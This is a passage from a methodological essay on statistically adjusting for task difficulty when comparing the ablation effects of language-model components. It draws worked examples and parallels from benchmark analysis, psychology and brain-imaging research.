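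Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, which makes their activations more alike. For GSM8K, they propose that maths problems have few valid methods, so the models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they acknowledge that they devised this explanation after seeing the result. In either case, high similarity on hard problems is weak evidence of shared reasoning. In a separate comparison, models with random weights had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Cui and colleagues likewise found that similar inputs can make even random networks look alike.

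A single adjusted similarity could be misleading if the relationship between two components changes with task difficulty. Two heads might have unrelated residuals on easy tasks and closely related ones on hard tasks. Regression removes the average influence of difficulty on each head's effects, but not this difference, so the correlation over all tasks would describe neither group well. Calculating the adjusted similarity separately for easy and hard tasks would show the difference, though each figure would be based on fewer tasks.

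### Subtracting a known shared part

When a model learns several tasks one after another, researchers can remove the shared part of two measurements without having to estimate it. A task vector is the change that training on a task makes to a model's weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained a model in four successive stages, on maths, search, e-commerce and following instructions. If w₀ stands for the original weights, w₁ for the weights after the maths stage and w₂ for the weights after the search stage, then

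w₂ − w₀ = (w₁ − w₀) + (w₂ − w₁)

When search training follows maths training, a search vector measured from the original model contains the entire maths vector. As an invented example, suppose maths training moves the weights 5 units, from w₀ to w₁, and search training then moves them 1 unit at a right angle to the first move, from w₁ to w₂. The cosine similarity of w₁ − w₀ and w₂ − w₀ is 5/√(5² + 1²) = 0.98, although the two stages made unrelated changes. Measuring the search vector from w₁ instead gives a cosine similarity of 0.

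Wang and colleagues also had a separate model trained for each of the four tasks, so they could compare the tasks without any shared training history. In a two-dimensional projection of the weights, these models lay in clearly different directions. Each stage of the successive training moved the weights towards the model for that task, but never fully aligned them with it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tasks require only partly aligned changes, although a two-dimensional projection can't show the exact angles.

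Subtracting the earlier weights is safer here than regressing on an estimated difficulty, because the researchers have the exact weights and know that they enter the later vector with a coefficient of exactly 1. Difficulty and its coefficient must both be estimated, and the work of Jo and colleagues shows how much such an estimate can depend on which models the analysis includes.

Regression could also hide a real effect. Regressing the later vector on the earlier one without an intercept always leaves a residual at a right angle to the earlier vector, so the cosine is zero even if the later stage reversed part of the earlier change to the weights. Subtraction would give a negative cosine in that case. Later training can undo earlier training. During the e-commerce stage, for example, the model's score fell from 23.3% to 6.0% on a maths competition and from 45.2% to 14.6% on a search benchmark.

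Even exact subtraction may not reveal everything that two tasks have in common. Maths training raised the score on the search benchmark from 13.3% to 22.0% before any search training. The search stage did not have to reteach the skills the model had learned from maths, so the two stages could make unrelated changes even though the tasks use some of the same skills.

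## Errors that the adjustment introduces

Mistakes in estimating difficulty, or its influence on each component, can leave much of the effect of difficulty in the comparison, hide a real similarity between components, or create a negative similarity.

### Noise in the difficulty variable

Take two components like A and B in the earlier example, whose raw correlation of 0.8 comes entirely from difficulty. But suppose the difficulty variable has a reliability of 0.7, so that noise makes up 30% of its variance. Its correlation with each fingerprint then falls from √0.8 ≈ 0.89 to √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75, and the partial correlation is no longer zero but

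(0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

where 0.56 is the square of that weaker correlation. The noise flattens the regression line, so the regression removes only 70% of the variance that difficulty causes. The other 30% stays in both lists of residuals and keeps them similar. In general, if a share u of the difficulty variance remains, the adjusted similarity of these two components is

0.8u / (0.8u + 0.2)

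Adjusting for even a fairly accurate difficulty variable leaves some of the effect of difficulty in place. Suppose that true baseline accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, and that the researcher measures it on 100 questions per task, with a standard error of about 5 points. The reliability is 400/425 = 0.94, and the adjusted similarity is still 0.19. Measuring difficulty on only half of the questions keeps luck in the baseline out of the comparison, but it doubles the error variance. Reliability then falls to 0.89, and the adjusted similarity rises to 0.31.

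A difficulty variable can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. Guan and colleagues' best scale correlated with agents' failures at 0.44. If a difficulty variable correlated with true difficulty at that level, the regression would lower the similarity only from 0.80 to 0.76.

The problem is familiar in the social sciences. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, a spurious partial correlation appeared 92% of the time.

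They also calculated how often a test at the 5% level would find a relation that the confounder fully explains:

| Observations | Confounder's correlation with each variable | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

False positives become more frequent down the table even though the correlations get weaker, because more data reduces random error but not bias. For the two components above, the expected adjusted similarity stays at 0.55 however many tasks the researcher adds, while the range of values around zero that chance could produce narrows. The pair would pass a 5% test about a quarter of the time with 8 tasks and about 98% of the time with 46.

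In these calculations, false positives usually peak at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because extremely noisy measures hardly correlate with anything. This peak occurs only if the variable of interest is noisy too. If the fingerprints are accurate and only the difficulty variable is noisy, false positives keep increasing as its reliability falls.

The remedy that takes the least compute is to measure difficulty more reliably by using more questions. Measuring baseline accuracy requires running only the intact model, so extra questions take little compute compared with ablating every component on them. With k times as many questions, a reliability of ρ becomes kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. Using eight times as many questions would raise a reliability of 0.7 to 0.95 and lower the adjusted similarity from 0.55 to 0.17.

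Another remedy is to model the measurement error. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the true value of the confounder as an unobserved variable and allow for error in the measured one. For the two components, this amounts to dividing 0.56 by the reliability of 0.7, which restores the correct value of 0.80 and gives an adjusted similarity of zero. If the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis for a range of assumed values. The result can depend heavily on the assumed value. A reliability of 0.8 gives an adjusted similarity of 0.33, 0.65 gives −0.44, and 0.6 gives −2, which is impossible for a correlation.

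Westfall and Yarkoni used two personality questionnaires, completed by 604 adults, to predict 60 kinds of behaviour. Three of the traits are supposed to be the same in both questionnaires. Ordinary regression still found many behaviours that both versions of a trait seemed to predict independently. Once the model corrected for measurement error, such cases almost disappeared.

Correct modelling needs a lot of data, and few suites have as many as 80 tasks. In a simulation with a strong confounder, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability took about 80 observations when the confounder was measured without error, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when its reliability was 0.4.

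### Too few tasks

Two unrelated components rarely have an adjusted similarity of exactly zero. With n tasks and k difficulty variables, chance values have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1 − k). For one difficulty variable, this is 0.41 with 8 tasks and 0.15 with 46.

The k appears because residuals are less free to vary than the original effects. Eight effects can take any values, but the residuals from a straight line have to add up to zero and have to be uncorrelated with the difficulty variable. Given any six of them, a researcher could usually work out the other two. The test for a partial correlation takes this into account:

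t = r·√[df / (1 − r²)], with df = n − 2 − k

Here df stands for degrees of freedom. The correlation has to exceed the following values to be significant at the 5% level:

| Tasks | Difficulty variables | Degrees of freedom | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 46 | 1 | 43 | 0.29 |

If a researcher runs an ordinary correlation test on the saved residuals, the test does not account for the earlier regression. It uses the threshold for eight observations, 0.71, shown in the first row. With one difficulty variable, 7.6% of unrelated pairs would then pass instead of 5%. With three variables, 18% would pass, and with five, half would.

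Subtracting k from the degrees of freedom corrects this. Squared terms and bins also count toward k, so sorting 46 tasks into ten bins uses up nine degrees of freedom and raises the threshold from 0.29 to 0.32. The corrected formula still assumes that the tasks are independent. Five versions of the same arithmetic task provide less information than five different tasks, so the real threshold for a suite with many near-duplicates is higher than the formula gives.

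### Curved relations

A straight-line fit can completely miss a strong curved relation. Suppose effects follow the steepness of the logistic curve, p(1 − p), and five tasks have baseline accuracies of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The effects are then proportional to 9, 21, 25, 21 and 9. They rise and fall symmetrically, so the best straight line is flat and removes nothing. If this curve accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated fingerprints, their similarity is 0.8 both before and after the adjustment.

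The size of the error depends on the range of tasks. With baselines of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the effects only fall as the baseline rises, and a straight line explains 92% of their variance. The remaining 8% still produces an adjusted similarity of 0.24, because the residuals contain little else.

Plotting each component's residuals against difficulty usually reveals the problem. If most components have positive residuals on tasks of medium difficulty and negative ones at both ends, the regression needs a squared term or bins. However, a squared term is more sensitive to noise. If difficulty is roughly normally distributed and measured from its mean, squaring it lowers its reliability from 0.7 to 0.49. If the relation is purely curved, the regression would then remove only about half of the difficulty variance and leave an adjusted similarity of 0.67.

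### Noise in the residuals

The errors so far make unrelated components look similar. Noise in the effects themselves can make similar components look unrelated. If a fingerprint has reliability R, and difficulty accounts for a share s of its variance, removing difficulty perfectly leaves residuals with a reliability of

(R − s) / (1 − s)

The regression removes much of the real variance but none of the noise, which lowers reliability. When it removes 80% of the total variance (s = 0.8), a reliability of 0.95 falls to 0.75, 0.90 falls to 0.50, and 0.85 falls to 0.25.

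Suppose two components have the same true effects on every task, and each is measured with a reliability of 0.85. If their errors are independent, their raw similarity is 0.85 and their adjusted similarity is 0.25. With 46 tasks, 0.25 is not significant, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that difficulty explained the whole resemblance.

A researcher can check how noisy the residuals are by calculating each component's residuals separately from two halves of the questions and correlating the two lists. This correlation is the reliability of the residuals. If it is only 0.25, then a correlation of 0.25 with another component measured on the same number of questions is as high as one could expect. Dividing the correlation between components by the reliability corrects for the noise on average, but when the reliability is this low, small errors in estimating it change the result a great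 deal.

Errors in a shared baseline can have the opposite effect, making unrelated components look similar. The regression does not remove these errors if the difficulty variable comes from other questions.

Benchmark scores show how much noisier the remainder can be. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the results of 153 models on the 1,140 programming tasks of BigCodeBench. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. When the models were split into random halves, agreement between the halves was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 from the third on. The preprint's bibliography still contains placeholder identifiers, so its figures deserve some caution.

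They also calculated an "effective dimensionality", which is 1 if a single component captures all the variance and increases as the variance spreads over more components. It was 28.9 after they removed each task's average pass rate, and 62.3 after they also removed each model's average. A table of independent random scores of the same size would have a value of about 135, so the increase mostly means that removing the models' averages made the scores look more like noise, not that the models have more distinct abilities.

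### Using the average effect as difficulty

A researcher might use the average damage that ablations do on each task as the measure of its difficulty, rather than measuring difficulty separately. This is convenient, but it forces the residuals to be negatively correlated.

For J components, let m(t) be the average of their effects on task t. Regressing component j's effects on m gives a slope b(j) = Cov(e(j), m)/Var(m). The effects of all components add up to J·m, so the slopes add up to

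Σb(j) = Cov(J·m, m)/Var(m) = J

The intercepts are a(j) = ē(j) − b(j)·m̄, where the bars denote averages over tasks, and they add up to J·m̄ − J·m̄ = 0. On every task, the residuals therefore add up to

J·m(t) − 0 − J·m(t) = 0

If one component's residual is positive on some task, the others' residuals on that task have to be negative on balance. A sum that is always zero has no variance, so the variances and covariances of the residuals also add up to zero. If every component's residuals have the same variance v and r̄ is their average correlation,

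J·v + J(J − 1)·r̄·v = 0, so r̄ = −1/(J − 1)

Removing the average leaves residuals with an average correlation of −0.33 for 4 components, −0.09 for 12 and −0.007 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Each value is the lowest average correlation possible for that number of lists, because the variance of a sum cannot be negative.

Leaving the two components being compared out of the average avoids the constraint but makes the difficulty variable noisy again. Suppose again that difficulty has a variance of 4 and the independent specific effects a variance of 1. With 4 components, only two are left to average, and the adjusted similarity is 0.31, compared with −0.33 when all 4 are averaged. With 12 components, it is 0.09, compared with −0.09. The true value is zero in both cases. A difficulty variable from outside the set of components, such as well-measured baseline accuracy, is better. If only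 the average of all J components is available, the researcher should at least compare the results with −1/(J − 1) rather than with zero.

The adjustment can produce large negative correlations even when there are many components. Suppose 100 heads form two groups of 50, with identical specific effects within each group and unrelated effects between groups. Subtracting the average across heads makes the two groups' residuals exact opposites. Every pair within a group then correlates at 1, and every pair across groups correlates at −1 even though the groups' specific effects are unrelated. The average correlation over all pairs is still only −0.01.

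### The dispute over global signal regression

Brain imaging researchers have argued about this effect since 2009. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen at thousands of points in the brain, called voxels. Researchers treat two regions as functionally connected if their signals rise and fall together while a person rests. The global signal is the average over all voxels, and global signal regression removes it from each voxel's signal. In this comparison, a voxel corresponds to a model component, and a moment in time corresponds to a task.

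Murphy and Fox, who had led opposite sides of the dispute, recount it in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (2017). A well-known 2005 study that used this regression reported that two large brain networks were anticorrelated, with one becoming less active as the other became more active. Four years later, Murphy's group showed that the regression makes negative correlations mathematically inevitable and advised against using it. Fox's group confirmed the mathematics but found features of the networks that this effect could not explain, and judged that the method could be useful.

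One argument for the regression is that it removes the effects of breathing and movement, which influence the whole brain. It can also make the remaining positive correlations more specific and match the known anatomy more closely. The algebra centres the correlations roughly on zero, but it does not determine which regions will be anticorrelated or whether the pattern will be the same in different people. In one experiment with awake rats, two regions were anticorrelated with and without the regression. Under anaesthesia they were not anticorrelated even after the regression, which is hard to explain if the algebra alone produced the anticorrelation.

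The global signal also contains brain activity, which is the argument against regressing it out. In monkeys, electrical activity at a single cortical site correlates with the MRI signal across nearly the whole cortex. In simulations, the regression has created differences between groups in regions where there were none. In people with electrodes on the brain, it has produced anticorrelations that the electrical recordings did not show.

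Recent studies give mixed evidence on global signal regression. *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals* (2025) reports that the method does not change connectivity derived from electrical recordings at the scalp, which supports its use. *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines for motion correction* (2025) found that adding it to one set of corrections strengthened the relation between brain connectivity and behaviour. But *A new fMRI quality metric using multi-echo information* (2026) found that it worsened predictions of people's characteristics. In that study, heartbeat and breathing explained only 20% of the global signal on average, which suggests that much of the rest could be brain activity, although the measures of both are imperfect.

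Fasoli, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model predicts emergence and structure*, tested whether the pattern of anticorrelations carries information. They built a model of 34 regions of the mouse cortex from its anatomical connections and fitted it to connectivity calculated without global signal regression. After the regression, the model's connectivity correlated at 0.57 with that of real mice, although they had not fitted the model to this. The test is less independent than it sounds, because if the global signal is the average over the same regions, the covariances before the regression determine those after it. A model that gets the first set roughly right should therefore do fairly well on the second.

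The choice can change a study's conclusions considerably. *Network-Based Analysis Reveals Functional Connectivity Related to Internet Addiction Tendency* (2016) repeated its analysis without the regression, and only 23% of the connections it found matched the original results. Murphy and Fox now agree that neither version is the true one. They compare the problem to studying ripples on a windy pond. The movement of the whole surface shows the wind's direction, but it may have to be removed to find where a pebble fell in.

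### Negative correlations between benchmarks

The same algebra affects claims about language models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined whether AI models have something like the general intelligence factor of human psychology. The analysis used the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions). The scores on every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component captured 90% of the variance. After removing that component, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

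The adjustment itself forces nearly all of that average correlation. A benchmark's loading is its weight in the principal component, and each model's residuals, multiplied by their loadings, add up to zero. The loadings here range from 0.44 to 0.46, while five equal loadings would each be 0.447. Removing the component is therefore almost the same as removing each model's average standardized score. With five benchmarks and equal residual variances, the average correlation has to be close to −0.25, the lowest possible value, even if there are no trade-offs between the benchmarks.

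Krakauer also points out that in a smaller set of four benchmarks, four of the six correlations were negative in two successive periods. But the loadings were nearly equal there too, at least in the earlier period, so the adjustment forces the average correlation to about −0.33. One would therefore expect pairs to remain negative even without any trade-off.

The algebra does not determine which pairs are positive. The residual correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA. Krakauer interprets this as a division between reasoning and execution. The positive correlations partly account for the −0.80, since the seven negative ones must average about −0.5 for the overall average to be −0.24. But −0.80 is well below −0.5, and the correlation for that pair was below −0.7 in both periods.

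A curved relation between ability and score could produce the same division. Good models soon approach 100% on GSM8K, whereas GPQA scores started to rise later. Suppose that an easy and a hard benchmark measure the same ability, and that five increasingly able models score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on the easy one and 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50% on the hard one. These scores follow two logistic curves four logits apart. Regressing each set on ability with a straight line leaves residuals that correlate at −0.98, because one curve flattens where the other steepens. The two groups of benchmarks that Krakauer found may differ in difficulty rather than in the kind of ability they measure.

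The evidence for these groups is also weak. Each period includes only seven models with all five scores, and the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 in the first period to 0.13 in the second. A permutation test found no significant second component, but it could hardly have found one, because that component needed an eigenvalue (its share of the total variance of 5) of 1.48, and the first component's eigenvalue of 4.50 left only 0.50 for all the others.

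Krakauer also removed the linear trend in release date. Unlike removing the first principal component, which takes out too much, this adjustment uses a variable from outside the scores and does not force any correlation to be negative. All ten correlations were then positive, averaging 0.71. That average probably overstates what the benchmarks share beyond general progress. Models released in the same month can differ greatly in ability, and release date accounts for only 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark, so much of the general factor remains in the residuals.

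A negative correlation between benchmarks can also come from how the models were selected, even when no general factor has been removed. Among 188 models from a public leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between unadjusted scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Adjusting for the number of parameters hardly changed it. Selection seems to be responsible, since these were the models with detailed public results, and a disproportionate number were well known. If models become well known for doing well on at least one benchmark, those that do badly on both will be missing, which by itself makes the scores look opposed. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation between MATH and MuSR was about +0.5.

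## When difficulty is part of the mechanism

A regression on difficulty gives the same residuals no matter why difficulty and effects are related. It therefore can't show whether a researcher should remove difficulty, because that depends on what causes what. In the table below, arrows point from cause to effect.

| Role of the difficulty variable | Example | Result of adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|
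| Confounder | effect of A ← headroom → effect of B | Removes a misleading similarity |
| Mediator | content of the task → number of reasoning steps → effects of A and B | Removes part of a real similarity |
| Collider | contribution of A → baseline accuracy ← contribution of B | Creates a false correlation |

Headroom is a confounder because it limits the damage from removing a component, whatever that component does. The number of reasoning steps can be a confounder too, since long calculations are more fragile than short ones. But if two components carry out the steps, the number of steps is why a task needs both. The number of steps is then a mediator, and adjusting for it hides what the components have in common.

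### Two interpretations of one table

In the example with eight tasks, components A and B had a raw similarity of 0.80 and an adjusted similarity of 0. If baseline accuracy matters only because of headroom, the adjusted similarity of 0 means that the two components' effects have nothing in common apart from headroom.

Now suppose that tasks 1 to 4 are seven-step calculations of a familiar kind, while tasks 5 to 8 are three-step calculations in a notation that was rare in the model's training data. The model does better on the longer calculations because it was trained more on that kind. A and B both carry out steps, and removing either one lowers the score by an average of 2 points per step.

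Regressing the effects on the number of steps predicts a loss of 14 points on tasks 1 to 4 and 6 points on tasks 5 to 8. These predictions are the same as before, so the residuals are too, and the adjusted similarity is again 0. This time, however, the regression has subtracted the effect of the job that A and B share. The smaller pattern that remains, 2 points up or down, might come from something incidental such as the format of the prompts. A shares that pattern with C, so A and C would appear to match perfectly even though C's effects don't depend on the number of steps.

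The table can't show which interpretation is right, because every task with a baseline of 90% has seven steps and every task with a baseline of 50% has three. A researcher would need tasks where the two don't go together, such as seven-step calculations with a baseline of 50%. The number of steps would explain the pattern better if removing A or B lowered scores on those tasks by about 14 points, and headroom would explain it better if the drop were about 6 points.

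### Identical correlations from different causes

More data of the same kind would not show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with energy intake, sodium intake and blood pressure. If sodium intake influences both energy intake and blood pressure, it is a confounder. If people who eat more take in more sodium, which then raises their blood pressure, it is a mediator. The two cases differ only in the direction of the effect between sodium intake and energy intake, but they can produce exactly the same correlations, and researchers use the same statistical test for both.

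Suppose each variable has a standard deviation of 1 and each arrow has a strength of √0.8. Whether sodium intake is a mediator or a confounder, energy intake and blood pressure correlate at √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8, and their partial correlation given sodium intake is 0. Reducing energy intake by one standard deviation would lower blood pressure by 0.8 standard deviations if sodium intake is a mediator, but the same reduction would have no effect if it is a confounder.

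Baseline accuracy is ambiguous in the same way. It may limit how far accuracy can fall when a researcher removes either component. But component A may also raise baseline accuracy on some tasks, so accuracy can fall further when the researcher removes B.

### Baseline accuracy as a consequence

If both components influence baseline accuracy, it is a collider. Suppose that baseline accuracy on each task is the sum of a contribution from A, a contribution from B, and a remainder from the rest of the network. The three are independent across tasks, and removing a component takes away exactly its own contribution. If the contributions each have a variance of 1 and the remainder has a variance of 2, baseline accuracy has a variance of 4. Each contribution then correlates with baseline accuracy at 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.5, and the adjusted similarity is

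(0 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.25/0.75 ≈ −0.33

A and B are unrelated, so the correct value is 0. The negative correlation arises because the regression in effect compares tasks with the same baseline accuracy. Among those tasks, a larger contribution from A means that B and the rest of the network together contributed less. The adjustment can also hide a real similarity. With the same variances, it would reduce a true correlation of 0.41 to zero.

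This bias grows with the components' share of the variance in baseline accuracy. If two independent components each account for a share q, their adjusted similarity is −q/(1 − q). The bias is close to zero for two heads among many equally important ones, but it could be much larger for the mechanisms that Borobia and colleagues removed, each of which spans many layers.

Measuring baseline accuracy on separate questions doesn't solve this problem, because the components influence accuracy on those questions too. A difficulty variable from outside the model, such as other models' failure rate, avoids the bias.

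When headroom also matters, baseline accuracy is both a confounder and a collider, so adjusting for it removes the confounding but introduces collider bias. Measuring effects by the logit gap between the right and wrong answers reduces the need to adjust, because that gap has no floor at chance.

### Keeping only correct answers

Some studies, including one by Han and colleagues, hold accuracy constant by keeping only the questions the model answers correctly. This can create the same kind of bias, because the components help determine which questions those are.

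Suppose that a model can answer a question using either A or B, and that each works on half of the questions, independently of the other. The model gets 75% of the questions right. In one third of those cases only A works, in another third only B works, and in the rest both do. A working and B working are therefore uncorrelated over all questions, but have a correlation of −0.5 over the questions the model gets right.

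Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this kind of filter changes a different result. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects the computation that produces the answer. Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems with linked operations, changed an intermediate value, and checked for compliance, meaning that the model gave the new correct answer.

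Let y be 1 if the model complies on a problem and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be 1 if it solved the original problem and 0 if it didn't. With E for the average over all problems, the compliance rate is E[yc]/E[c] among correctly solved problems and E[y] among all problems. The gap between them is

E[yc]/E[c] − E[y] = (E[yc] − E[y]·E[c]) / E[c] = Cov(y, c) / P(c = 1)

The filter therefore makes no difference if compliance and correctness are uncorrelated. In the largest test, GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of 1,000 problems. It complied on 50.7% of all problems but on 58.1% of those it had solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, of which only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant.

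Difficulty could explain the gap if harder problems lower both correctness and compliance. To examine this, Pan and Pan divided the problems into strata by the number of operations that they could have edited, and used the identity

Cov(y, c) = covariance of the strata's averages + average covariance within strata

In GLM-5.3, 42.8% of the gap lay between strata. In DeepSeek-v4-flash, the share was 21.9%, with a confidence interval that included zero. The share also depends on the measure of difficulty. When GLM-5.3's problems were grouped by how far the edit moved the correct answer, only 26.6% of the gap lay between groups.

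Pan and Pan warn that these shares are descriptive and don't show how much of the gap difficulty causes. Measuring that would require varying difficulty while holding the other causes of correctness fixed. The rest of the gap could come from aspects of difficulty not captured by the number of operations, or from collider bias if models sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut that bypasses the written reasoning. A detector found no shortcuts in the main runs, but it would miss a model that used a correct hint without mentioning it.

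Another, simpler explanation is that the models solved each edited problem as a separate task, so compliance partly measures accuracy on a second, very similar problem. Compliance should therefore correlate with accuracy on the original problem even among equally hard problems. Pan and Pan also counted missing answers as failures to comply, which made the gaps larger. Their advice to include incorrectly answered problems whenever compliance can be measured for them still holds.

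The same identity applies to components. In the example with eight tasks, the effects of A and B have a covariance of 16, all of it between the two levels of difficulty. The effects of A and C have a covariance of 4, all of it within the levels. A researcher can report the between-level and within-level shares without deciding whether difficulty is a confounder or a mediator.

### Reaction time in brain imaging

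Brain imaging researchers have disagreed about a similar adjustment for reaction time, which they often use to measure how difficult a person finds a task. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* (2014) explains the concern that one condition may produce more brain activity than another just because it takes longer, even if both use the same mechanism. Many researchers keep only correct trials to rule out differences in accuracy, but in the past few also accounted for reaction time. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* (2009) cites a survey in which only 9% of 170 fMRI studies had done so.

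Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, argued that this omission is especially risky when researchers use a classifier to read information from patterns of activity. In a typical study, researchers train one classifier per person to tell which of two rules that person is following, such as which button to press for which picture. They then test whether the classifiers' average accuracy is above chance.

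Suppose half the participants find rule 1 harder and the other half find rule 2 harder. A region that only responds to effort will show a difference of +1 in half the people and −1 in the rest. A conventional analysis averages these differences to zero. But each person's classifier can use the difference in either direction. If every classifier is 60% accurate, the average is also 60%, and the region will seem to represent the rules. Making the rules equally difficult on average therefore doesn't prevent this error.

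Todd and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their own data, the classifiers seemed to decode the rules from activity in the prefrontal cortex, while a conventional analysis found nothing. The classifiers' results disappeared when the researchers controlled for differences in reaction time. According to Discover's *fMRI More Voxels More Problems*, they objected only to claims that a region represents some information, not to claims that its activity can predict behaviour.

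In reply, Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, removed reaction time from their own data in two ways. Each had at most a negligible effect on how well classifiers could identify the rules. They accept that classifiers are less specific than conventional analyses, since a classifier may pick up any difference between two conditions. But they argue for more careful design and interpretation rather than a less sensitive method, which would miss real differences.

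The two findings are compatible, since reaction time may explain the results in one dataset but not in another. If decoding survives the adjustment, linear differences in reaction time probably don't explain it. A loss of decoding is harder to interpret, because reaction time may have been a confounder or part of the process under study. A region that applies a rule may need longer to apply a harder one, so reaction time would partly reflect that region's work. The loss can also come from the regression itself. Snoek and colleagues found that fitting it to all the data before training a classifier can push accuracy below chance.

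*Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* illustrates this ambiguity. Part of the medial frontal cortex is usually more active when a task presents conflicting information, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared trials with equal reaction times. This fits the theory that the region monitors conflict, because conflict also slows people down. The researchers note that the result would fit equally well if the region were involved in sustained attention, arousal or effort, and that a larger study might still find a small difference.

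Several later studies have controlled for reaction time and found that it made little difference. *Hierarchical Representation of Multistep Tasks in Multiple-Demand and Default Mode Networks* (2020) added differences in reaction time to its model, and the main findings did not change. In *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes*, Wisniewski, Forstmann and Brass (2019) regressed out reaction time before decoding whether people had received a high or low reward, and this also had no strong effect. Their participants switched between two tasks with equal average reaction times, but the argument of Todd and colleagues implies that individual participants could still have been faster at one task than the other.

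Another check leaves the original data unchanged, so it can't erase a mechanism that takes time. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* (2025) compared brain activity while people thought about themselves and about someone else. Thinking about themselves took longer. A classifier distinguished the two conditions with 63.14% accuracy, but a classifier trained to distinguish slow blocks of trials from fast ones reached only 51.71%, which was not significantly better than chance. Speed alone is therefore unlikely to explain the first result.

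### Do harder problems use more layers?

If particular components of a language model do extra work on harder problems, removing difficulty from a comparison could hide what those components do. The evidence that models work this way is mixed. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short stories about families. In a two-step story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister called Elizabeth, and the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The main stories had 2 to 10 steps. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to find it in one pass through its layers.

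One method was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This shows which word the model would predict if it stopped there. In some of the larger pre-trained models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task.

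They also used activation patching to trace at which layers information about one relationship reached other words in the story. This generally happened at earlier layers in longer stories, which they interpret as the model using more layers to combine information. This analysis used at most 30 stories per condition, and only those where changing the relationship changed the model's prediction. The stories were therefore selected by the model's behaviour, although its answers did not have to be correct.

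The clearest evidence came from GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on the task. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights, accuracy on longer stories rose later in the network, especially in larger models. When training changed only the attention weights, answers appeared at about the same depth for all lengths, but the models still used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

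Curth and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that found no sign that models use more of their depth on harder problems. They suggest that those studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to detect a difference. This explanation is plausible, but Curth and colleagues' own results come from one artificial task, and the strongest come from models that had lost their general language ability during training.

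In a model like that, removing either of two late layers might reduce performance slightly on short stories and a lot on long ones. Regressing out the number of steps would remove much of the similarity between the two layers, even though handling the extra steps may be what they have in common.

These models could also help separate the number of steps from headroom. They learned to solve stories of every length in their training data, so headroom should vary little with story length. If two layers' effects still rose together as stories got longer, headroom would be an unlikely explanation, although performance on long stories might be more fragile. Testing this would require removing the layers, because patching shows where information travels, not how much damage removing a layer does.

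The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of work. Adding a sibling to the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, and the trained models generally attended less to sibling relationships than to others. A ten-step story with many siblings may therefore take less work than a shorter one with several parents.

### Choosing an adjustment for a claim

The right adjustment depends on the claim and on how the researcher measured difficulty. These questions help to decide:

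- Is the claim only that removing either component harms the same tasks? If so, raw similarity is enough, because the claim doesn't depend on why the damage occurs.
- Would the difficulty variable change the effect of almost any component, whatever its function? If so, as with headroom, a claim about shared function requires removing it.
- Do the components do the work that the difficulty variable measures? If so, that variable should stay in the comparison. The researcher can still adjust for headroom separately.
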